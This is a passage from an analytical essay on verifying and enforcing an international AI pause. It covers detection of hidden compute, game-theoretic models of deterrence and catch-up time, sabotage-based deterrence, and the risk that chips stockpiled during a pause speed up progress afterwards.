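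Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws roughly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is a manageable list for an investigator to check. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw constant power, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mines. A 0.1-megawatt cluster would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers. A government running a covert project could also order its utilities to falsify their records.

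### Informants and surprise inspections

Spies and whistleblowers can expose even a project in a small building, because somebody has to install the chips, maintain them and do the research. MIRI's draft would protect and reward researchers who report secret work. But smaller projects employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information how well intelligence agencies would do by combining all their methods. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter guessed that espionage would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project in a world where the great powers had already dismantled their chip factories.

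Challenge inspections let a party demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. They work best when inspectors have a tip. If a hidden cluster were among the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, 100 random inspections would have an 8 to 30 percent chance of finding it. If it were among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the chance would be at most 1 percent. A hidden site would probably not be on any list of data centres.

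### Networks of small sites

Because MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration, a violator could try to spread a training run across many small sites connected over the internet. The draft prohibited this from the start, but each site would look legal on its own. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny any link to the rest.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks that led to a change in the draft. The original definition of a cluster counted only the speed of the chips. Because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, an unregistered site could hold far more memory than 16 H100s, and memory helps determine how large a model a site can train. The new definition also requires a site to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the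 amount in 16 H100s.

The simulation suggests that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The increase in sites probably matters more than the increase in cost. A government that badly wanted the model could pay double, but MIRI expects the network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Suppose each site had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being exposed by an informant or by accident. The chance of at least one exposure in a year would be 22 percent with 5,000 sites and 71 percent with 25,000.

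Exposing one site might not reveal the rest of the network, although inspectors could look for traces of its connections. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than any yet attempted, so the factors of two and five are rough. MIRI's conclusion that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret still seems reasonable for frontier-scale training, but it would be weaker for a model that needed only a few hundred sites.

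### Plan A's estimate

Plan A expects inspectors to locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with AI Futures Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly puts about 99 percent of AI compute in large sites that governments could declare.

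A single project would not get everything that inspectors missed. In the scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world had about 200 million at the start of 2029:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners, gives a higher median of about 0.5 percent for a competent Chinese attempt. The planners' 80 percent range for an effort that starts a year before the deal is 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

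The ratio of 1 in 400 overstates the project's disadvantage, because no company ever trained on all the world's chips. About half of those chips were used for AI research and development, which makes the ratio 1 in 200, and many companies shared that half. Another planner made a more useful comparison in a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, writing that the covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

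### Why would one year of work take a decade?

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2031. One reader estimated that the covert project would need until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader asked why a year of work would take the covert project more than ten years, especially when Plan A requires companies to publish their research.

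The planners answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. If research speed is proportional to compute, which is the simplest assumption, a project with one thirtieth of a leading company's chips needs 30 years to do what that company does in one. The project could then quite plausibly take a decade or more, even with some help from published methods.

The trouble is that better methods make the hidden chips more productive. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the covert project can use all of the improvement, then after T years it has done

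(g^T − 1) ÷ (30 × ln g)

years of a leading company's work. Setting this equal to one gives its breakout time to superintelligence, if the goal was a year away when the pause began:

| Yearly efficiency gain the project can use | Breakout time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| 1.2-fold | 10 years |
| 1.4-fold | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years |

The planners' answer therefore works only if algorithmic gains slow to about 1.2-fold a year, and recent estimates are threefold to sixfold. By the rough calculation used earlier, that would require cutting research effort by around nine tenths. Plan A tries to slow new methods, and it gets much of its progress from additional chips, which inspectors can guard. One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If the commenter is right, the project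 would need about four to five years.

Some methods might not leak to covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that under full research transparency, covert projects would get 67 percent of progress in algorithms and data and 10 percent of progress embodied in model weights. It attributes half of all progress to algorithms and data and the other half to training compute, so about 38 percent of the total would leak. If only two thirds of a threefold yearly gain leaked, the breakout time would rise from 3.2 years to a little over four.

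In one planner's judgement, the leak would fall to 24 percent of all progress if auditors worked in isolation and passed on only agreed safety information, and to 7 percent under near-total secrecy. But the planner also judges that the public and most governments would see only 40 percent of the information relevant to safety decisions in the first case and none in the second, compared with 90 percent under full transparency.

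Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms before the participating governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A violator could therefore adopt all the prohibited ones almost at once, as Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Its covert models might then improve faster than the legal models that inspectors were watching, and the slow progress of the legal models would give a false sense of security.

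Several things would make the project slower than the table suggests. Compute would have grown rapidly during the last year before superintelligence, so that year contains more work than a year at the starting level. The project's staff would find it hard to use the best legal models for research, because monitors would be looking for that. Chips also wear out. One commenter thought most fail after about five years, and with no efficiency gains the project would have done only a sixth of the work by then. With threefold gains, however, it would finish before most of its chips failed.

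Research speed may also depend less on compute than the formula assumes, since good ideas and engineers matter too. In that case, the project would go faster. Three to seven years seems a safer planning assumption than ten, unless the agreement also suppresses most research on methods. Starting later would shorten the project further, because less work would remain. The planners agree that covert projects become much more worrying if a deal begins when AI is already doing most of the research.

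In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the planner gave a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 20 percent chance to the broader outcome that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. These figures fit the evidence better than a confident prediction of a date in the 2040s.

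Hidden chips would matter more under a complete shutdown. A planner argued in the *AI 2040* discussion that 100,000 of them would give little advantage in Plan A, where the legal companies keep advancing, but might give a significant one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry and halted AI progress for ten years. A critic replied that a smarter model would also be less useful in that world, because its owner would have few data centres and robots for it to control, and building more would attract attention.

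### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping prohibited work on monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each task, they look for a breaking point, the amount of compute below which the available methods no longer work.

They found that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should keep working as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors follow each chip individually, so it matters little whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. But if fewer chips were needed, more people could commit a violation and enforcement would cost more. If tracking new chips failed, the parties could shut down the few factories that make them. Secret chip factories might become feasible one day, but they would be larger and easier to spot than the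 data centres they supplied.

Verification fails first at finding undeclared chips, because the buildings that house small clusters look ordinary. Two of the eight proposals in the comparison include no measures for finding such chips. The table below shows how large a hidden site would have to be to exceed different FLOP ceilings within a year, again assuming its chips run at 40 percent of top speed.

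| Ceiling on a training run | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft | 80 | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | One other | 800 | Probably not |
| 10^26 FLOP | None of the eight | 8,000 | Perhaps |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two others | 80,000 | Probably, unless well disguised |

A violator could exceed MIRI's ceiling with equipment that fits in a shipping container. The ceiling includes a safety margin, so exceeding it would not by itself be a disaster. The compute needed to train a dangerous model matters more, but nobody knows how much that is. If it were 10^27 FLOP today, a violator would need 80,000 H100s for a year. If training efficiency tripled every year, the violator would need about 8,900 after two years, a cluster slightly smaller than satellites can reliably find, and about 1,000 after four.

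Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless don't recommend concentrating research on detection, because the other two tasks may be easier to improve. If inspectors kept every new chip out of unmonitored sites, they would have to find the hidden stock only once, and it would shrink as chips failed. Controlling chip production is therefore the best long-term defence against covert projects, if efficiency improves more slowly than the hidden chips wear out.

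Astral Codex Ten warns that once universities have enough hardware to train a dangerous model, no agreement can work between countries that distrust each other, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. One commenter on *AI 2040* therefore wanted to ban the publication of advanced methods and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method as soon as a laboratory discovered it, and each could run it on any chips it had hidden.

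## How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Inspectors who cannot find every hidden chip may still find enough to deter cheating. A government considering a covert project would weigh the potential gain against the chance of being caught in time and the consequences. Gan worked through this calculation in the November 2026 model that supplied the earlier figures on followers and leaders. In his main example, each country needs only about a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time, but the agreement still becomes too expensive to maintain after less than nineteen months.

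### From a lead to catch-up time

In Gan's formula, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. Once the leader stops, a gap of size G therefore shrinks by a + δG a month. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which takes

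T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u is the follower's rate of gain from the leader divided by its rate of gain from its own research, both measured when the leader stopped. In the earlier example of a 60-point gap, the follower gained 8 points a month from the leader and 2 from its own research, so u is 8 ÷ 2, or 4, and δ is 8 ÷ 60, or about 0.133. The follower takes ln 5 ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up, although it was only six months behind.

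The ratio between the two periods depends on u alone:

T* ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a u of zero and closes a six-month lead in six months. A follower with a u of 4 takes 12 months.

Gan also used the formula in reverse, starting from the AI Futures Project's suggested lead of four to eight months and catch-up time of about 12 months. For both to hold, the follower must get 94 percent of its progress from the leader if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight. With the seven-month gap that Finke uses, the share would be about 70 percent. All of these shares depend on the 12-month figure, which is a judgement.

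The full model also accounts for accelerating research. Chips double every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models also speed up research, by a factor of ten as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming every human scientist. Gan set the remaining values so that a six-month lag still gives a 12-month catch-up time. The follower then closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace.

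A leader acting alone could slow down instead of stopping. It could keep its lead while using less than 1 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, but it would end up with almost no time to respond to anything. Slowing down at the wrong moment can also increase worldwide risk. Gan tested a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe. The rule cut the risk posed by the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 percent but raised the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower caught up just when the models were most dangerous.

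### The bet a violator makes

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each could gain by advancing in secret. Gan assigns a payoff of 1 to a country's survival and another 4 to full control over the outcome. The countries split that 4 evenly unless one breaks out. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

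| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the other keeps waiting | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both held back.

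Monitoring changes the bet. Gan measures it by m, the average number of findings a month while a violation continues. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The response window, w, is the follower's catch-up time less the time that a response takes. If the other country finds the violation within the window, it resumes its own programme and the violator gets the race payoff. Otherwise the violator gets the breakout payoff. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

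3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging this gives the minimum amount of monitoring:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperation − race)]

ξ measures the temptation to break out. In Gan's main example, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The example assumes the response takes no time, so the window is the full 12 months and the countries need 0.383 ÷ 12, or 0.0319, findings a month. At that rate, a violation would continue for 31 months on average before anyone found it, and the chance of a finding within the first 12 months is 32 percent. That chance is enough to deter a breakout because a violator caught in time loses 1.5, while a successful one gains only 0.7.

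A 32 percent chance is a modest requirement. At declared data centres, the checks described earlier should raise an alarm within hours or weeks. The requirement is harder to meet at hidden sites. In the earlier illustration, a network of 5,000 small sites had a 22 percent chance of exposure in a year, which would be too low to deter anyone with these payoffs. With 25,000 sites the chance was 71 percent, more than twice the level required.

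### The most that either side would pay

Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month, so the minimum of 0.0319 findings a month costs each country 0.86. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. That limits monitoring to 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

Dividing ξ by this ceiling gives the shortest response window at which an agreement can work:

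0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the breakout time is shorter, the countries could still deter each other, but the burdens of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefits to them. If it is longer, an agreement is possible but not certain. A country that expects the other to cheat still does best by cheating too, so mutual suspicion can prevent an agreement that would benefit both.

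### Why the time runs out

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. The table shows how this affects the agreement in Gan's example. Without an agreement, each country would get 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Average time to a finding | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
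|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 months | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring. The gap between the two countries' best models is still as wide as on the first day, so comparing the models would show no change.

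In Gan's equations, catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows, so a cap on the total number of chips would stop the fall. This is a strong argument for the power in MIRI's draft to limit chip production. But better training methods would have the same effect as more chips, and Gan assumes that both countries stop capability research completely. If a ceiling on training runs left that research legal, catch-up time would fall faster than he calculates.

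### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
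| The follower expects 45 percent of control after a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and the model applies only to violations that begin by month 31.8. A violator that started later would not catch up before the pause ended.

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. The earlier timing test allowed two months for a decision and one for action. With that delay, the agreement would last only until about month 7 on Gan's figures. The IAEA board took fifteen months to refer Iran, three months longer than the whole 12-month window.

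Shared safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulations, if the follower matches the leader's safety work during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third. He applies that reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the cooperation payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The gain remains only if the extra inspections add less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

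The countries could also lengthen the window by making it harder to catch up. Secure laboratories would slow the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, and halving that rate adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. Export controls would slow the follower's own research, and slowing it by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms would shorten the catch-up time.

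Reducing the reward for cheating may be more effective than either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable because a defector would struggle to build a large lead. In Gan's example, lowering the breakout payoff from 3.2 to 2.8 would cut the critical window from 6.89 months to 3.3. The agreement would then last as long as it would if the cost of monitoring were halved.

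Agreements between near equals are the hardest to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader does not need to learn from anyone and closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, such an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries' models are equally good, a violator is ahead from its first day of cheating, so the agreement's duration depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead must be worth 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months would be enough, it cannot start.

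China is probably closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to its leader. That follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has at least 5.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, so its chips must equal more than 5.5 percent of the American total. A follower with about 7 percent of the leader's compute would do its own research at 27 percent of the leader's pace. Gan calculates that it would catch up in 9.1 months and that the agreement would last until month 8. Chips are only a rough guide to research strength, but month 8 fits the available data better than month 18.9.

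### How far to trust the dates

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Raising the value of full control from 4 to 5 moves the end of the agreement in his model from month 18.9 to about month 14, while lowering it to 3 moves the end to about month 30. A negotiator cannot know which value is right for the other government, and might not know it for their own. The model is useful for showing which changes help and roughly how they compare, but its dates are illustrations.

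With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence in Gan's model, a country that cheated at the start would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Countries in the model comply because cheating would leave them worse off on average, so a leader who was reckless, desperate or badly informed might cheat anyway. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 that the agreement is worth to each of them, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Governments that regard a successful breakout as a catastrophe would need much cheaper monitoring, or physical limits that lengthen the window.

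The game's definition of success is also doubtful. A follower wins by passing the frozen leader, but in Gan's own simulation the leader waits out the whole pause and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. Unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, this follower has little reason to cheat, and the leader becomes the bigger worry. Gan assumes that the response window for a violation by the leader stays at 12 months. If it shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

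He also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments accept it. False alarms would make monitoring less valuable because they could end an agreement that nobody had broken. He counts the money and staff needed for monitoring but leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspections might expose.

### Would anyone restart?

The whole calculation depends on the threat of a race, so a country that catches the other cheating must prefer racing to waiting. In the main example it does, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. By restarting development, the country regains its half of control, worth 2, with a 60 percent chance of surviving, for an expected gain of 1.2. That exceeds the 0.6 in extra development costs plus the 0.2 it loses because the race makes survival less likely.

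The threat fails if a race looks too dangerous. Gan repeated the exercise with the risks from his simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. Recovering half of control is then worth only 0.4, less than the development costs alone. The injured country would rather let the violator continue, and because the violator can predict this, no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement becomes too expensive by month 10.4, so it works for only about four months.

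When Gan assumed a lower risk, with a race ending in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, the threat to restart the race was credible from the first day, but the agreement prevented so little harm that the countries would pay for monitoring only until month 0.1. At half the price, they would pay until month 5.3. An agreement enforced by the threat of a race thus suits governments that are moderately worried about AI, because the most worried governments have the strongest reason to sign but the least reason to restart the race.

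During the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that a possible violator will not fear detection unless the consequences outweigh the gains. He examined the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. In January 1961, he brought the argument to a wider audience with "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs*.

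*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's 1961 article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets, and thought that sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought that restoring the earlier military balance would not be enough, because a violator could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to show that it would go further, by accepting a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race.

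Gan's threatened restart is a restorative measure of this kind. It deters in his example because the violator gives up an agreement it valued at 2.5 for a race worth 1.0. But Iklé's objection applies to a government that never valued the agreement much and signed it to slow the other side down. An added punishment would help deter both kinds of government. If the violator lost another 1.0 after a finding, Gan's formula would give a critical window of 4.4 months, and the agreement would last until about month 30. However, punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too. Once the violation has happened, the injured country could avoid that harm by restarting without the punishment, so it would have to commit to the punishment beforehand in a way that the other side believed.

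Governments have often been slow to respond even when they were sure of a violation. The State Department found Russia in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in every annual report from 2014 to 2017, according to the research site Russia Matters. In the National Interest (2014), Acton argued against leaving the treaty in retaliation, because withdrawal would damage the security of the United States and its allies. He recommended better detection of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to deny Russia some of the benefit of its violation. The United States withdrew in 2019, five years after its first public accusation. Acton's advice made sense for a missile whose effect on the military balance was limited and slow. For an AI agreement, five years is several times longer than any response window in Gan's example.

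Parts of the record are encouraging. Roberts points out that later treaties created standing bodies to handle suspected violations, which Iklé had not foreseen, and that an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. He also describes two recurring obstacles. States had little interest in acting on violations that did not threaten them, so Middle Eastern countries did little about North Korea and East Asian countries did little about Iraq. Allies also often doubted American evidence, partly because the United States had failed to substantiate earlier accusations, such as the "Yellow Rain" claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. The first obstacle would matter less in a treaty between two AI powers, since each would feel directly threatened by the other's violations. The second would be serious if the evidence of a hidden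 data centre came from spies whom neither government could identify in public.

### Deterrence by sabotage

An injured country might not have to choose between racing and waiting if it could stop the violator's project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such action already exists. They say large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, so any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. They think this deterrent could hold back superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations.

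Sabotage has a great advantage over restarting as a way to enforce an agreement, because it does not require a government to do what it fears. But it may deter less. If an attack merely put both countries back in the pause, the violator would have lost only its investment and could try again. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes a similar objection from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, that a country loses about as much by stopping a programme voluntarily as by having someone else destroy it. To deter as well as the threat of a race does in Gan's example, an attack would have to make the violator lose 1.5, its entire gain from the agreement. Destroying data centres that also serve ordinary customers might cause that large a loss, but it would look far more like an act of war.

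Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat would be credible. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI capabilities improve step by step, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. The attacker would also risk retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Even a successful attack might not stop the defender for long, since it could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put it underground. At the construction speeds described earlier, a country that still had chips could replace a data centre in 4 to 16 months.

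MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress, and considers the proposed red lines too unclear to monitor. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the deterrent might not last. If states harden their projects against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles remains, which the paper considers unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics have taken the nuclear analogy too literally. Sabotage would happen before the rival gained its advantage, so the attacker would not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat would work even if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. They propose a red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also argue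 that vague threats can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond.

That example supports them less than it seems to, because automating a little more research each month is not a sudden and obvious attack like shutting down a power grid. An agreement would solve much of this problem by setting a line that both sides accept in advance, such as a FLOP ceiling or a limit on unregistered chips. A state that crossed it would have fewer grounds to call the response unprovoked. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead to verified agreements and then to help enforce them. MIRI's draft treaty would use force in much the same way, by permitting cyber or military action as a last resort.

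Security presents a harder dilemma because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains, a project would have to be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* says that states that wanted the threat of sabotage or attack to work might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But a rival that can get in to sabotage a model may also be able to copy its weights, which would eliminate most of the catch-up time that the agreement relies on.

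Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of power. If it did, he puts the chance that it would respond with serious sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage delays AI development by six months or more. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that the delay depends on all three steps happening.

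He adds that even a successful standoff would need verification to last, since each side would otherwise be tempted to break out in secret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that this kind of deterrence depends on seeing what rivals are doing, and that its proponents underestimate how hard this is. Sabotage can shorten the response time once a project is found, but a state cannot attack a data centre it has not located, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

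## Whether a pause stores up faster progress for later

In Gan's model, chips that accumulate during a pause help a follower catch up. They might also make AI progress faster for everyone once the pause ends. Critics of pauses call a store of unused chips or methods an overhang, and their argument has four premises:

1. Factories keep making chips during the pause, so the stock grows.
2. Researchers keep discovering better training methods.
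3. The agreement stops companies from using either to build more capable AI.
4. If the agreement collapses, the parties can use the stored chips and methods all at once.

If all four hold, AI would advance faster after the collapse than it would have done without a pause.

The argument became prominent in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents replied that companies would keep buying chips during the pause and make a bigger jump afterwards. No leading laboratory paused, so the prediction was not tested. A six-month pause could have stored up only half a year's worth of chips. Plan A would last about ten years, with companies building data centres throughout, so an overhang is a much more serious problem for it.

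### Davidson's arithmetic

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, made this case against Plan A in July 2026. He compares the new data centres to dry tinder that a city piles up inside its walls while holding back a fire outside. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Plan A stops companies from starting one around 2030. In Davidson's example, an explosion starting then would have lasted a year.

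In Plan A, the world's compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year from 2030 to 2033. Over three years that comes to 10^2.1, a little more than 100-fold. Another year at that pace and six slower years add roughly a further 100-fold by 2040. Davidson combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a surge about five times faster:

- By 2033, compute has grown by 10^2, so a surge is 5^2 = 25 times faster and takes about two weeks.
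- By 2040, compute has grown by 10^4, so a surge is 5^4 = 625 times faster and takes about 14 hours.

On these figures, breakout time to superintelligence would fall from a year to two weeks after three years in which everybody complied.

The number of possible violators would also grow, because more companies and countries would acquire the chips and methods needed for a very fast surge. Each would have reason to start first, for fear that another might.

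How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an uncontrolled surge was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a surge altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A's data centres could allow a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

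### How much do extra chips speed up research?

This argument relies mostly on growth in the stock of chips, since Davidson's figures come from that growth alone. The figures depend on how fast the stock grows and how much research speeds up with more chips.

The forecast of fivefold growth a year is for an unusual economy, one whose output is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In Plan A, there are about 200 million at the start of 2029, a tenfold increase in three years. If the stock grew only that fast between 2030 and 2033, a one-year surge would take ten weeks in 2033 instead of two.

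Estimates of the effect on research also vary. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Lawfare in August that ten times the compute might make a surge only three times faster. His organisation's suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, give a higher estimate of a sixfold slowdown with a tenth of the compute (80 percent range 3.5 to 8). Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

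| Speed-up from ten times the compute | One-year surge in 2033 | One-year surge in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Kokotajlo) | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 3.5-fold (AI Futures Project, low) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5-fold (Davidson) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6-fold (AI Futures Project, central) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project, high) | 6 days | 2 hours |

The AI Futures Project's written estimate was about having less compute, and having more may not speed up progress by as much as having less slows it down. Extra chips also do little for experiments that must run in sequence. A surge of a few weeks in 2033 is plausible, but one of a few hours in 2040 is hard to believe, because researchers would have to remove nearly every other source of delay at once.

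Even six weeks would be far too short in the earlier example, where detection, decision and response took six months. Kokotajlo acknowledges the problem. He told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only one month away by 2033 because of progress made in between.

The evidence about stored methods is weaker. The prohibited algorithms that companies publish under Plan A would add to the overhang, but a commenter under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that more than 90 percent of algorithmic progress follows from growth in compute. If so, an agreement that froze the number of chips would also store up fewer methods, while one that let the number grow would keep adding to the stock of both chips and methods. The AI Futures Project would like researchers to answer a closely related question about how much limits on large experiments would slow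 software progress.

### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Plan A would put each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, so that the owner would destroy the chips before they could be captured. The planners call this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The American sites would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the Chinese sites would be in Canada. American chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted permission from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.

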